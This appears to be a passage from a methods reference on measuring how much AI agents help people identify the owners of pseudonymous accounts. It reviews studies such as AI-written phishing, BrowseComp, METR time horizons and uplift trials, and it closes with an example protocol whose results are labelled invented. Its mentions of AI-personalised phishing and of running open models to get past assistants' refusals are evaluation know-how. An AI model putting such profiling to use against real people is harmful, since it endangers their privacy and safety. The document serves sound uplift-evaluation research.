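Fraudsters research people too, but they need to learn only enough to write a convincing message. In 2024 Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues tested an AI tool that looked up each target online, built a profile and wrote a phishing email based on it. They divided 101 participants into four groups and counted how many clicked the link in the email they received.

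| Type of email | Participants who clicked |
|---|---|
| Arbitrary phishing email | 12% |
| Email by human experts | 54% |
| Email by AI alone | 54% |
| Email by AI with a person's help | 56% |

The AI's research was accurate and useful for 88% of the participants and produced an inaccurate profile for 4%. Unlike most of the tests of agents described so far, this one tested a person alone, AI alone and the two together, so its results can be used to estimate the effect of AI both as a replacement for a person and as an assistant to one. The click rate stayed the same when AI replaced the experts and rose by two percentage points when a person was added to the AI.

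With about 25 people in each group, though, neither result is precise. Equal click rates in two groups of that size are compatible with a true difference of up to about 28 percentage points in either direction. The gap between 12% and 54% is too large to be due to chance, but the arbitrary emails differed from the others in both research and writing, so the gap doesn't measure how much the research contributed.

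Clicks are also an imprecise measure of research quality. An email that mentioned the right hospital might be enough to get Saltmarsh's owner to click, and a far more thorough profile might not make her any more likely to. The experts and the AI could therefore have got the same number of clicks with research of very different quality.

Heiding and colleagues calculated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable, but only for attackers with large audiences, who can spread the cost of setting up the tool over thousands of emails. Unlike the 18-fold saving on investigations, this figure includes revenue. Someone who wants to deceive one particular person would save at most about half an hour of research and writing, if an expert needs no longer than that for a single email.

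## Timed benchmarks and randomised trials from other fields

The paid investigators stopped after about four hours, so nobody knows how long they would have needed to match the agent's best score. Researchers in other fields have faced the same problem when timing people on hard web searches and software tasks. Some have also run randomised trials, which assign people by chance to work with or without AI. None of the participants had to identify the person behind an anonymous account, but many of the lessons about measuring speed also apply to that task.

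### Questions that take people hours

BrowseComp, a benchmark from OpenAI, is the closest of these tests to open-source investigation. Its 1,266 questions have short answers that are easy to check but hard to find on the web. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), the question writers made sure that another person couldn't answer any of them correctly within ten minutes. They also kept only questions that the AI systems of the time, including an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research, couldn't answer correctly.

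OpenAI's original BrowseComp paper reports that people solved about 30% of the questions they tried and could give up on a question after two hours. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of how search agents reach their answers, used BrowseComp to screen the people who would write its own questions. Candidates, who had a degree and experience labelling data, had to solve at least two of ten questions using only web search and spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. Someone who can solve 10% of such questions would pass about a quarter of the time, and someone who can solve 30% would pass 85% of the time. A baseline of people who passed would therefore describe fairly good searchers.

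Removing the easy questions lowers the human score. Suppose a person could identify 40% of a forum's users within ten minutes and 30% of the rest within two hours. That person would identify 58% of all the users, but only 30% of those in a test that left out the quick cases. The designers of GAIA, an older benchmark, chose questions that ordinary people can answer. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) reports that people solve around 90% of even GAIA's hardest questions in about 20 minutes. GAIA and the newer benchmark both ask people to find things online, and the gap between 30% and 90% comes largely from how their designers chose the questions.

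In tests published in May 2026, the model MiniMax M2.5 answered 73% of BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 70%. Stronger models have come out since. Scoring over four attempts overstates how useful a model would be, because a user wouldn't know which answer to believe. If the attempts are independent, a model that scores 73% over four attempts could score anywhere from 28% to 73% on a single attempt. MiniMax M2.5 could do about as well as the human searchers or answer more than twice as many questions correctly.

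Part of that score comes from memory. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions without a search tool. In another experiment, the researchers had six models search a fixed library from which every document supporting the right answer had been removed. The models averaged 6%, compared with 26% when they didn't search. They had been using search mainly to confirm their guesses, and abandoned correct ones when they found no support.

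To test search without this help, the researchers wrote 335 new questions about obscure events from the previous 90 days. They dropped any question that one of three people could solve within half an hour. Without search, all the models scored below 2%. With search, they scored roughly 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people needed about as much effort on the new questions as on BrowseComp's. BrowseComp therefore overstates an agent's advantage over a person when the model has never read about the target, as is probably the case with Saltmarsh's owner.

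### When people give up

If someone gives up after two hours, we know only that finding the answer would have taken them longer than that, if they could have found it at all. Statisticians call such a time censored.

As in the earlier example of failed searches for Hacker News users, leaving these people out makes human searchers look faster than they are. Suppose everyone has the same chance of finding the answer in each hour, and 30% find it within a two-hour limit. The successful searches take 56 minutes on average, but if everyone had continued until they succeeded, the average would have been 5.6 hours. In real searches, some people would never find the answer, so the average has no finite value.

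The Kaplan–Meier curve, a method from medical statistics, uses the information from people who give up. It counts each person for as long as they are searching. If $d_i$ people find the answer at time $t_i$, and $n_i$ were still searching just before, the estimated share still without an answer at time $t$ is

$$U(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Subtracting this from 1 gives an estimate of the success curve $S(t)$, with time as the resource spent. The table shows eight invented people who have up to six hours to identify Saltmarsh's owner.

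| Hours | What happens | Searching just before | Share without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person finds her | 8 | 88% |
| 2 | One person finds her | 7 | 75% |
| 2.5 | Two people give up | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | One person finds her | 4 | 56% |
| 5 | One person gives up | 3 | 56% |
| 6 | Two people run out of time | 2 | 56% |

The three successful searchers took 2.3 hours on average. The area under the curve up to the six-hour limit gives a fairer figure, which statisticians call the restricted mean:

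$$\int_0^6 U(t)\,dt = 4.5 \text{ hours}$$

This is the average time people spend without an answer during the six hours. Subtracting the same average for people with an agent would give the time saved per target within the limit, without requiring a guess about what would have happened later.

The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that the people who gave up would have done as well as those who continued. That is doubtful here, because investigators often stop when they run out of leads. If none of the three who gave up could have found her within six hours, the final share without an answer would be 63% instead of 56%.

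Which figure to use depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to pay for more hours needs to know what the people who gave up would have found with more time. If the question is whether a curious stranger would have identified Saltmarsh's owner, a stranger who gives up has failed, and practical obscurity has protected the owner. A person who confidently names the wrong woman after an hour has also failed, despite having a finishing time.

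### A scale made of human hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses human times to measure how difficult a task is. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe the method. Skilled professionals attempt software tasks against the clock, and the length of a task, $t$, is the geometric mean of the successful times. This kind of average gives less weight to one very slow attempt. Agents then try the same tasks, and the researchers fit a curve to each agent's results:

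$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The agent's time horizon, $h$, is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. This describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long o3 takes to do them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

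METR's method estimates task length from successful human attempts and discards the censored times of failed ones. On the longer tasks, this excluded 272 of 558 attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. The professionals were also new to the material, which makes tasks look longer. In a small experiment on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the agents' results fitted the contractors' times better. A "two-hour task" could therefore take an insider less than half an hour, much as a colleague from the pharmacy could recognise Saltmarsh without searching.

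The time a task takes a human is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is for an agent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks. For 29% of them, METR had no usable human timings and relied on an expert's estimate. Overall, longer tasks were harder for AI, but between 2 and 30 minutes length made almost no difference. Progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody has checked whether the same is true of investigations. If it is, an agent that can do three-minute look-ups may soon manage half-hour ones.

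Many searches would not count as long tasks on METR's scale, because METR excludes work that is easy to split among many people or agents. Reading 4,000 forum posts for any mention of a workplace is this kind of work, so an agent with a short time horizon could still save a great deal of time on it. The exclusion does not cover following a clue about a ferry to a stretch of coast, then to a honey show, and then to a name, because each step depends on the last.

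METR's original tasks became too easy for the best models, and METR came to consider time horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In a March note, METR (2026) also warned that the results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one mistake had lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models did worse at work that needs judgement. METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated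 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Deciding whether the evidence is strong enough to name someone also takes judgement, so the week-long figure may not apply to that part of an investigation.

A week-long time horizon does not mean that a user saves a week. In a January note, METR (2026) explained that converting a horizon into a speed-up requires timing people as they write prompts, wait for the AI, check its output and do the rest by hand. This takes detailed records, such as screen recordings.

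### Freezing the web

A researcher who tests people in January and an agent in June tests them on different versions of the web. If a beekeepers' association puts its old prize lists online in March, the agent has an easier task, and the researcher may credit the model for the agent's better result.

Bosse and colleagues built Deep Research Bench so that agents tested at different times can be compared on the same web pages. It has 89 research tasks, such as finding the original source of a claim or compiling a dataset. The researchers saved a collection of web pages for each task, with medians from about 10,000 to 111,000 pages depending on the kind of task. When an agent searches, the system runs a real web search, removes every result that isn't in the saved collection, and returns the rest with new summaries. Agents performed about as well on the saved pages as on the live web. The order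 of the results still comes from the live search, so a little new information can leak in.

The best agent, which ran on o3, scored 0.51 in spring 2025. Bosse and colleagues thought that a perfect agent would score only about 0.8, because some of the scoring is subjective, and that a smart generalist with ample time would score the same. They based the human figure on judgement and did not time anyone, so the benchmark doesn't show how much time an agent saves. The 0.51 is also a poor guide to what agents can do now, because o3 is several generations old.

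People could search saved pages too, and researchers could then test them months before or after the agent. But the collection would contain only the pages an automated crawler had saved, which puts people with unusual ideas or inside knowledge at a disadvantage. A beekeeper who knows that county associations print results in their newsletters might look for one and find nothing because the crawler hadn't saved it. For deanonymization, the collection would also be a ready-made file on a real person, which the researchers would have to protect.

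Some benchmarks report how long people took to write the tasks rather than to solve them. *A Benchmark for Deep Information Synthesis* (Paul, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) gives an average of 5.5 hours per task, which is how long experts took to find the data and write the question. A second person answered each question to check it, but the paper does not report how long that took. Dividing 5.5 hours by an agent's running time would therefore give a large but meaningless speed-up.

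### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Randomised trials measure what AI adds to a person's work, whereas benchmarks compare people with agents. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, describes the largest public trial of this kind in its field. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. Seventy-seven could use leading language models as well as the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together model a way of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

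| Outcome | With LLMs | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed it, among people who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the last difference is statistically significant. For the main outcome, four people succeeded in one group and five in the other, so the trial could have missed a real effect. Reliably detecting a rise from 6.6% to about 10% would take roughly 1,100 people in each group. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, they estimated that LLMs multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

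The researchers found a clearer difference in time on one task, growing cells. Using the restricted mean, they estimated that people with LLMs succeeded about six days earlier. This figure includes people who never succeeded, among them the 25 who left early or missed too many sessions. Participants worked on several tasks at once, so the six-day difference reflects their overall progress, not hours spent on the cells. The researchers found no significant difference in time on the other tasks. They also broke the work into 22 steps, and the LLM group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

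The LLM group submitted their first requests for materials earlier than the other group, but asked for the right materials about as often. An agent could similarly give a detective a first suspect within minutes without helping to find the right person. If a trial measured only the time to the first answer, this would look like a large gain.

The two groups, neither of which had tried the other condition, also formed different opinions of AI. Between the second week and the eighth, people without LLMs became more convinced that LLMs would have helped them, while people with LLMs became less convinced.

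### Novices at a computer

In a study also from February 2026, Zhang and colleagues gave novices written and computer-based biology problems. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with and without LLMs. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, each worked in only one condition. Alternating keeps a person's ability the same across conditions, but it isn't random, so one condition could have had easier questions.

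Novices with LLMs were 4.2 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% range of 2.6 to 6.9. Online investigation is more like this work than like growing cells, since it is done almost entirely on a screen. But a 4.2-fold rise in accuracy is possible only when people without AI are right less than a quarter of the time. The paid investigators answered 55% of their questions correctly, so no tool could have raised their accuracy more than about 1.8-fold. People who already do fairly well would gain mostly by finishing faster.

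LLMs working alone often scored higher than novices using them ($S_A > S_{HA}$ in the earlier notation), so in those cases the person made the result worse. A trial that measures only assisted novices would understate what someone could get by accepting the model's answers.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the novices with experts who had no LLMs. The novices with LLMs did better on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so if the novices spent longer, some of their advantage came from the extra time.

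The study's method of recording answers would suit investigations. Participants entered their best guess and their confidence in it at regular intervals. Scoring each guess would show how success grows with time, and whether the AI helps mostly in the first hour or the last.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR's trials of software developers measured time directly. Experienced developers listed tasks they meant to do on their own open-source projects, and the researchers randomly allowed or banned AI for each task. In the first trial, from early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR (2026) reported in a February note that the developers' estimates of how much AI sped them up were unreliable. An investigator's impression that an agent saved a day may also be unreliable, as may the volunteers' estimate of 30 hours per dossier.

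METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones.

| Developers | Time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, original developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later results are compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because the trial lost the developers and tasks that benefited most from AI. More developers than before declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, though lower pay may also have put them off. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

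A trial can miss much of the time AI saves if developers hold back some of their tasks. Suppose every task takes ten hours without AI, and AI cuts half of them to one hour but doesn't speed up the rest. AI then saves 45% of the total time. If developers hold back two-thirds of the tasks that AI would speed up, the measured saving falls to 22.5%. Detectives who chose their own cases for a trial could cause the same error. Assigning the cases would prevent it, though detectives who rely on agents might still refuse to take part.

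Developers also found it hard to record their time, because they worked on something else while an agent ran. An investigator may spend five minutes starting an agent and reading its answer, even if the agent takes an hour. The total time matters to police looking for a missing child, but the time the investigator spends working matters more to someone who wants to identify thousands of people.

Surveys avoid the recruitment problem but rely on self-reported estimates, which are unreliable. In METR's May 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median worker reported that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR sees reasons to doubt that the gain is that large.

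### Two models instead of none

A newer design gives every participant AI and compares one model with another. In METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program for training a model run faster. The researchers randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

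This is the ratio of costs at equal success, $\rho(s)$, with time as the cost. Because everyone has AI, nobody has to go back to working by hand. The disadvantage is that the result shows only how much better one model is than another. To estimate the gain over having no AI, a researcher would need a second comparison at the same level of success. If $c_0$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the times needed with no AI, the older model and the newer one, then

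$$\frac{c_0(s)}{c_2(s)} = \frac{c_0(s)}{c_1(s)} \cdot \frac{c_1(s)}{c_2(s)}$$

If people with an older agent identified 60% of targets three times as fast as people without AI, and people with a newer agent did so 1.8 times as fast as those with the older one, the newer agent's total speed-up at 60% would be 5.4 times (3 × 1.8). Multiplying ratios measured at different success rates would give a number with no clear meaning.

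Speed is also easier to measure in METR's task than in an investigation. A program's running time can improve a little every few minutes, so one participant can produce a whole curve of progress over time. An investigator either has the right name or doesn't, so one search gives at most one finishing time, and researchers would need many searches to draw an equally detailed curve.

### Which results carry over

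AI from 2025 slowed experienced developers down, made little measurable difference to how many novices finished laboratory work, and quadrupled novices' accuracy on problems they could solve at a computer. These results vary too much to use as an estimate for investigators, who did not take part in any of the trials. Speed-ups could be much larger for investigation, because an agent can read a hundred web pages in the time a person reads one or two, while laboratory workers must wait days for cells to grow however good the advice is.

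The methods carry over better. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* groups 33 recommendations for such trials under five principles. One is that the outcome must capture the ability the researcher cares about. The guidelines warn against relying on measures such as speed, which AI can improve without making people more skilled. Speed is still a sensible outcome for deanonymization, provided that timing continues until the participant gives the correct answer, because a stalker who finds a woman's home address in ten minutes makes her less safe even if he is no better an investigator than before.

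A trial must also ensure that the difference between groups comes from the AI. Models can change during a long study. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through the research by Zhang and colleagues, but only 11% of their participants used it, and it made no significant difference. In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted using AI tools anyway, too few to change the conclusions. But if 30% of a control group secretly used an agent that raises success by 23 percentage points, the measured gain would shrink to 16 points. It gets harder to keep AI from a control group as search engines add AI answers, and Zhang and colleagues had to tell their control group to use a version of Google without them.

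The guidelines also recommend a p-value below 0.005, instead of the customary 0.05, before anyone announces a new effect. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the AI had no effect. The six-day saving in the laboratory had a p-value of 0.02, so it would not meet this threshold. The researchers also looked at the timing of several tasks, which made it more likely that one would show a difference by chance. A trial that measures success, time and errors for several kinds of target would run the same risk unless the researchers chose the main outcome in advance.

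## Choosing the human baseline

Nobody has yet timed people trying to identify who is behind an anonymous account, so a researcher measuring how much an agent adds to that task must design the human baseline from scratch. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines in AI evaluations and concluded that existing methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to reliably measure differences between people and models. In investigations, the choice of baseline may even determine whether people or agents appear to perform better.

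The agent that Paleka and colleagues built surpassed three professionals who worked for about four hours per target. Lin, Pi and colleagues at UC San Diego got the opposite result in *Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation*. They gave an automated system and a human analyst the names of ten consenting people and asked both to profile each person.

| | Analyst | Automated system |
|---|---|---|
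| Claims that were correct | 95% | 81% |
| Known facts found | 93% | 73% |
| Time per profile | 4.2 hours | 1.5 hours |

This analyst had no time limit, and the system ran on open models from the Qwen family. The study excluded data brokers, leaked data and paywalled sources, all of which might have helped the system, the analyst or both. The answer key came from the analyst's search, with corrections from the people profiled, so a true fact that only the system found may have counted as an error.

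### People

A novice baseline shows whether practical obscurity still protects Saltmarsh's owner from an ordinary stranger or a former partner. A professional baseline shows whether an agent can do a paid detective's job. Practised amateurs, such as regulars at missing-person competitions, are the best stand-in for a committed harasser who has learned investigation as a hobby.

A baseline of professionals understates what an agent adds for most people, and a baseline of novices overstates what it adds for the police. Mixing the two groups is worse, because the average describes neither. If professionals identify 60% of targets and novices 10%, an equal mix scores 35%. Each group therefore needs its own study arm and a definition that other researchers can apply, such as two years of paid investigative work for professionals.

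The result also depends on which members of a group are selected. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with forecasting bots. A team of the ten best bots almost tied with the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots lost by about 12 points per question. Similarly, a researcher who hires the three most celebrated investigators in the country will get a human score that doesn't represent investigators in general.

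A short practice case before the study begins would show how skilled each recruit is. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends measuring recruits' expertise and experience with AI before assigning them to conditions, because both are likely to affect how much AI helps.

### Tools

People in the no-AI condition should have the best ordinary tools that their group would use. For a novice, that means a search engine, social media and perhaps $20 to spend at a data broker. Professionals should keep their paid databases. Limiting everyone to a search engine would inflate the agent's measured uplift, and letting everyone use any AI they like would shrink it by an unknown amount.

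Ordinary chatbots should have a separate condition, since many people already use them. The agent condition should add the agent without removing any other resources, and people in every condition should have access to any paid database that the agent can query.

Palmieri and colleagues conclude that for now it is safest for AI to collect and sort material and for analysts to verify it and write the report. A study can't test this advice by running only an agent on its own, so the main AI condition should be people working with an agent. Also running the agent alone on the same targets takes little extra work and shows what the person contributes.

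Some participants in the no-AI group will use AI anyway. Screen recordings can reveal this, but excluding those participants from the analysis would leave a group of people who are unusually likely to follow rules. The main analysis should count everyone in the condition they were assigned to, with a second estimate for those who complied.

### Time

The UC San Diego figures show why a single finishing time isn't enough. The analyst took 2.8 times as long as the system but found more. If the analyst found facts at a steady pace, reaching the system's 73% took about 3.3 hours, which would make the system 2.2 times faster. But searches usually turn up the easy facts early. If the analyst progressed quickly at first and then leveled off at 95%, reaching 73% would have taken about 1.6 hours, and the system would have saved almost no time.

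Investigators could stop at checkpoints after 10 minutes, 30 minutes, one hour and two hours to enter their best answer, how sure they are, and whether they would be willing to name that person now. More frequent checkpoints would show in more detail how the answers change over time, but they would also interrupt people's work more and might push them into guessing.

People might eventually catch up with the agent if they had more than two hours. To find out, the researcher can give a random sample of attempts a much longer time limit. Letting investigators choose which cases to continue would bias the result, because they would pick the promising ones. When someone gives up early, the researcher should record the time and the reason.

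### Targets

The Hacker News users whom Lermen and colleagues tested had publicly linked their accounts to their names, so they were probably less careful than most. Volunteers who have never made such a link would be better subjects. They can prove that they control an account by messaging the researchers privately from it rather than posting publicly, which would leave a clue for the investigators.

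Each volunteer would give their name to a custodian, who holds the answers and takes no part in the searching. A checker who knows the name would then look for public pages that connect it with details in the volunteer's posts. Starting from the name is far easier than starting from the posts, and the results would sort the volunteers into those with many such pages, a few, or none.

Volunteers with none count as having no findable match, so the right response is to abstain. Researchers could instead invent these accounts to guarantee that there is nobody to find, but investigators might recognise the writing as artificial. Both people and agents should know that some targets are unfindable, but not how many.

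Leaving out people with small online footprints would raise everyone's success rate. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that most of their subjects had extensive academic or professional traces online, and that the results may not apply to people who have left few traces. A study should therefore report results separately for each level of footprint.

### Scoring and pay

Every attempt ends in a correct name, a wrong name or an abstention, and a study should report all three. Wrong names are themselves harmful, because each one could lead a harasser to an uninvolved person's home.

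People and agents will have comparable precision only if they are equally cautious, and pay can encourage this. Suppose a correct name earns a bonus and a wrong one costs $w$ times as much. Someone who is right with probability $p$ gains on average by naming a person only if

$$p > \frac{w}{1+w}$$

If the penalty for a wrong name is four times the bonus for a correct one, participants can expect to gain from naming someone only when they are at least 80% sure. The agent's instructions should state the same rule. Penalties should come out of earlier bonuses, never out of wages.

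Researchers should pay participants by the hour, because a fixed fee per target would tempt them to abandon hard cases. Hourly pay gives them a reason to spend longer than necessary on a case, but this does little damage when checkpoints record who already had the answer.

The measured time should run until the investigator is ready to vouch for an identification, including time spent checking the agent's suggestions. When the agent works alone, a person would check each name it suggests, and that time would also count.

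Dossiers need a different answer key, which the researcher can build by combining the claims from every condition into one shuffled list and asking the target to mark each as true or false, without showing which condition it came from. This avoids favouring whichever side searched first. Independent graders can assess claims that the target can't judge. *Principles and Guidelines* suggests requiring these graders to reach an agreement score of at least about 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement.

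### Crossover designs

In a crossover design, each investigator works on some targets with the agent and on others without it. The table shows a rotation with three conditions.

| | Targets A | Targets B | Targets C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator group 1 | Ordinary tools | Chatbot | Agent |
| Investigator group 2 | Agent | Ordinary tools | Chatbot |
| Investigator group 3 | Chatbot | Agent | Ordinary tools |

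Every group of investigators and every set of targets appears in all three conditions, so a highly skilled investigator or an easy target raises all three scores equally.

No investigator should see the same target twice. Someone who has already identified Saltmarsh's owner with a search engine would need only seconds to do it again with an agent, making the agent look more useful than it is. Even after a failed first attempt, the investigator would know about the ferry and which honey shows to rule out.

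The saving in recruits can be large. If each investigator attempts $m$ targets and the correlation between one person's results is $r$, a trial that keeps each person in a single condition needs

$$\frac{1+(m-1)\,r}{1-r}$$

times as many investigators as a crossover with two conditions. With eight targets each and a correlation of 0.2, that is three times as many. The formula assumes that the agent helps everybody about equally, so the real saving is usually smaller.

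Crossovers can understate the uplift because people learn from the agent. A novice who watches an agent look for a beekeeping club's newsletter may later try the same method without the agent, which would raise the no-agent score. If the order is randomised, the researcher can check for this by comparing the no-agent results of people who have already used the agent with those of people who haven't. If the results differ much, the safest estimate uses only each person's first condition, though this loses most of the precision.

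### Refusals, updates and a changing web

When Lin and colleagues asked commercial assistants to compile profiles, the assistants often refused, even though the request stated that the person had consented, but the team's own system compiled them. A study should therefore measure both what an ordinary customer gets and what a determined attacker could do.

Each of the two AI conditions can measure one of these. The chatbot condition should use a normal commercial product with its refusals intact. For the agent condition, researchers can use an open model or arrange research access with a developer, then report any remaining refusals.

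The agent's version should stay fixed throughout the study. Running it on the same few practice targets at the start and the end would reveal any unannounced change. Investigators should attempt each target in all conditions within the same week or two, so that no condition benefits from newly published pages. Saved copies of the web would exclude new pages but limit where investigators can look.

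The agent's results will also go out of date quickly. In Wilson's series, the professional forecasters led the bots by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 0.26 in the summer of 2026. The human results should last longer, so a later team could run a new agent on the same targets and compare it with the original investigators. Rerunning the old agent at the same time would show how much of any improvement came from changes to the web. The volunteers would have to agree to these later runs in advance.

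### Consent and data handling

The UC San Diego study is a useful starting point because its consent form is public. The form lists the kinds of sources the system will search and includes a warning that scattered facts may become more revealing once combined. Participants can withdraw until the final analysis. The researchers did not publish the full profiles, some of which were about 24 pages long, and withheld details of who the subjects were.

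Recruitment was still difficult because potential volunteers worried about how the team would collect and combine their data, and keeping evidence for every claim made the process feel more invasive. Lin and colleagues write that with more time they would have used stricter encryption, stored the evidence separately from the finished profiles, and explained how subjects could review or delete what the team kept. A new study should do all of this from the start and set a date for deleting any remaining data.

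The paper also describes the subjects as members of the research team in some places and as volunteers in others. Junior team members may find it hard to say no, so someone outside the team should collect consent.

A target can't consent on behalf of relatives. Antipov reports that one dossier in the study by Paleka and colleagues revealed that a volunteer's relative had been in a psychiatric institution. If a study only measures whether investigators found the right name, researchers can tell them not to record anything about other people, and should delete such material from the agent's logs. Researchers studying dossiers can't avoid relatives so easily, but they can leave relatives out of the questions.

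Investigators should work on computers that the researchers control, and must not contact the target or anyone who knows them. Investigators should also sign a confidentiality agreement, because they learn real names. Volunteers should give separate permission before their photographs are uploaded to a face-search service, because uploading gives the photographs to a company. People who are hiding from someone dangerous should not take part.

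These precautions conflict with open science. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends that researchers publish data on each participant, along with the instructions they gave the AI. For this task, publishing this could expose the volunteers and show others how to find people. 爱范儿 reports that Paleka and colleagues withheld their agent's implementation because of the risk of misuse. An independent auditor could inspect the full records and confirm the results, while the public version lists only the condition, time and outcome of each attempt.

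### What to report

The checklist below adapts the general advice in *Principles and Guidelines* to investigations.

| Subject | Details to report |
|---|---|
| People | Source of recruits, experience, pay, and dropouts in each condition |
| Tools | Every tool and database, spending limits, and whether search results included AI answers |
| AI | Model and version, tools, budget per target, and refusals |
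| Targets | Source of volunteers, size of footprint, share with no findable match, and starting material |
| Time | Limits, checkpoints, working time, elapsed time, and searches that people abandoned |
| Scoring | Correct names, wrong names, abstentions, checking time, and what the graders knew |
| Analysis | Main outcome chosen in advance, range of uncertainty, allowance for clustering, and changes to the plan |
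| Consent | Ethics review, storage, deletion date, and treatment of relatives |
| Funding | Money or free access from AI developers |

### An example protocol

The following protocol is an illustration written for this reference, and all its results are invented. It measures how much an agent helps people identify the owners of pseudonymous forum accounts.

The researchers recruit 48 novices, 12 practised amateurs and 12 professionals as investigators, and 48 volunteers as targets. Of the targets, 36 have a findable match and 12 don't. Each investigator attempts 12 targets, four with ordinary tools, four with a chatbot added and four with an agent added. One target in each set of four has no findable match. Investigators start from the posts on the target's account and have two hours per target, with checkpoints at 10 minutes, 30 minutes, one hour and two hours. Professionals get eight hours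 on one randomly chosen target in each condition. The agent also tries every target three times on its own, and a person checks the names it offers.

The main outcome is the share of findable targets that novices name correctly within an hour. The researchers expect 20% with ordinary tools and want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 45% with the agent. Using the strict p-value threshold of 0.005, the number of attempts needed in each condition is

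$$n = 13.3\cdot\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}\cdot\bigl[1+(k-1)\,r_I+(j-1)\,r_T\bigr]$$

$p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates. If all attempts are independent, the fraction and the 13.3 give 87 attempts. The bracket adjusts for clustering, where $k$ is the number of findable targets each novice attempts in a condition (three) and $j$ is the number of novices who attempt each target in that condition (four). The crossover cancels differences in general skill and difficulty, but the agent may still help some people more than others and work better on some targets. The correlations $r_I$ and $r_T$ represent these two effects. If each is 0.1, as assumed here, the bracket equals 1.5 and the study needs about 130 attempts. The 48 novices provide 144, which leaves some room for dropouts. A pilot study should check the assumed values.

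Recruiting enough targets matters as much as recruiting enough investigators. With 12 findable targets instead of 36, the study would need about 115 novices. With seven targets, no number of novices would be enough, because the result would depend too heavily on which seven people volunteered. The forecasting comparison had a similar problem. Wilson reports that the professionals' lead was tiny compared with the variation between questions, so asking more questions would have helped more than hiring more forecasters.

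The study would produce a table like this one.

| Investigators | Condition | Correct by 10 min | By 1 hour | By 2 hours | Wrong names per 100 attempts | Working hours per correct name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | Ordinary tools | 4% | 20% | 27% | 9 | 7.9 |
| Novices | With chatbot | 6% | 26% | 33% | 11 | 6.0 |
| Novices | With agent | 15% | 45% | 51% | 13 | 3.2 |
| Amateurs | Ordinary tools | 6% | 28% | 36% | 8 | 5.5 |
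| Amateurs | With chatbot | 8% | 33% | 42% | 8 | 4.5 |
| Amateurs | With agent | 19% | 53% | 58% | 8 | 2.5 |
| Professionals | Ordinary tools | 8% | 39% | 50% | 4 | 3.7 |
| Professionals | With chatbot | 11% | 44% | 53% | 4 | 3.3 |
| Professionals | With agent | 25% | 61% | 67% | 4 | 2.0 |
| None | Agent alone | 35% | 50% | 50% | 20 | 0.5 |

*Correct names are shares of findable targets. Wrong names are counted over all targets, including those with no findable match. The extra time in the eight-hour attempts is left out.*

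*Principles and Guidelines* offers a one-sentence template for stating such a result. Filled in, it would read roughly: "Among novices trying to name the owners of forum accounts, access to this version of the agent raised the share named correctly within an hour by 25 percentage points (95% range 12 to 38), compared with ordinary tools, over the six weeks of the study." Claims about other people, tasks or models would need further evidence.

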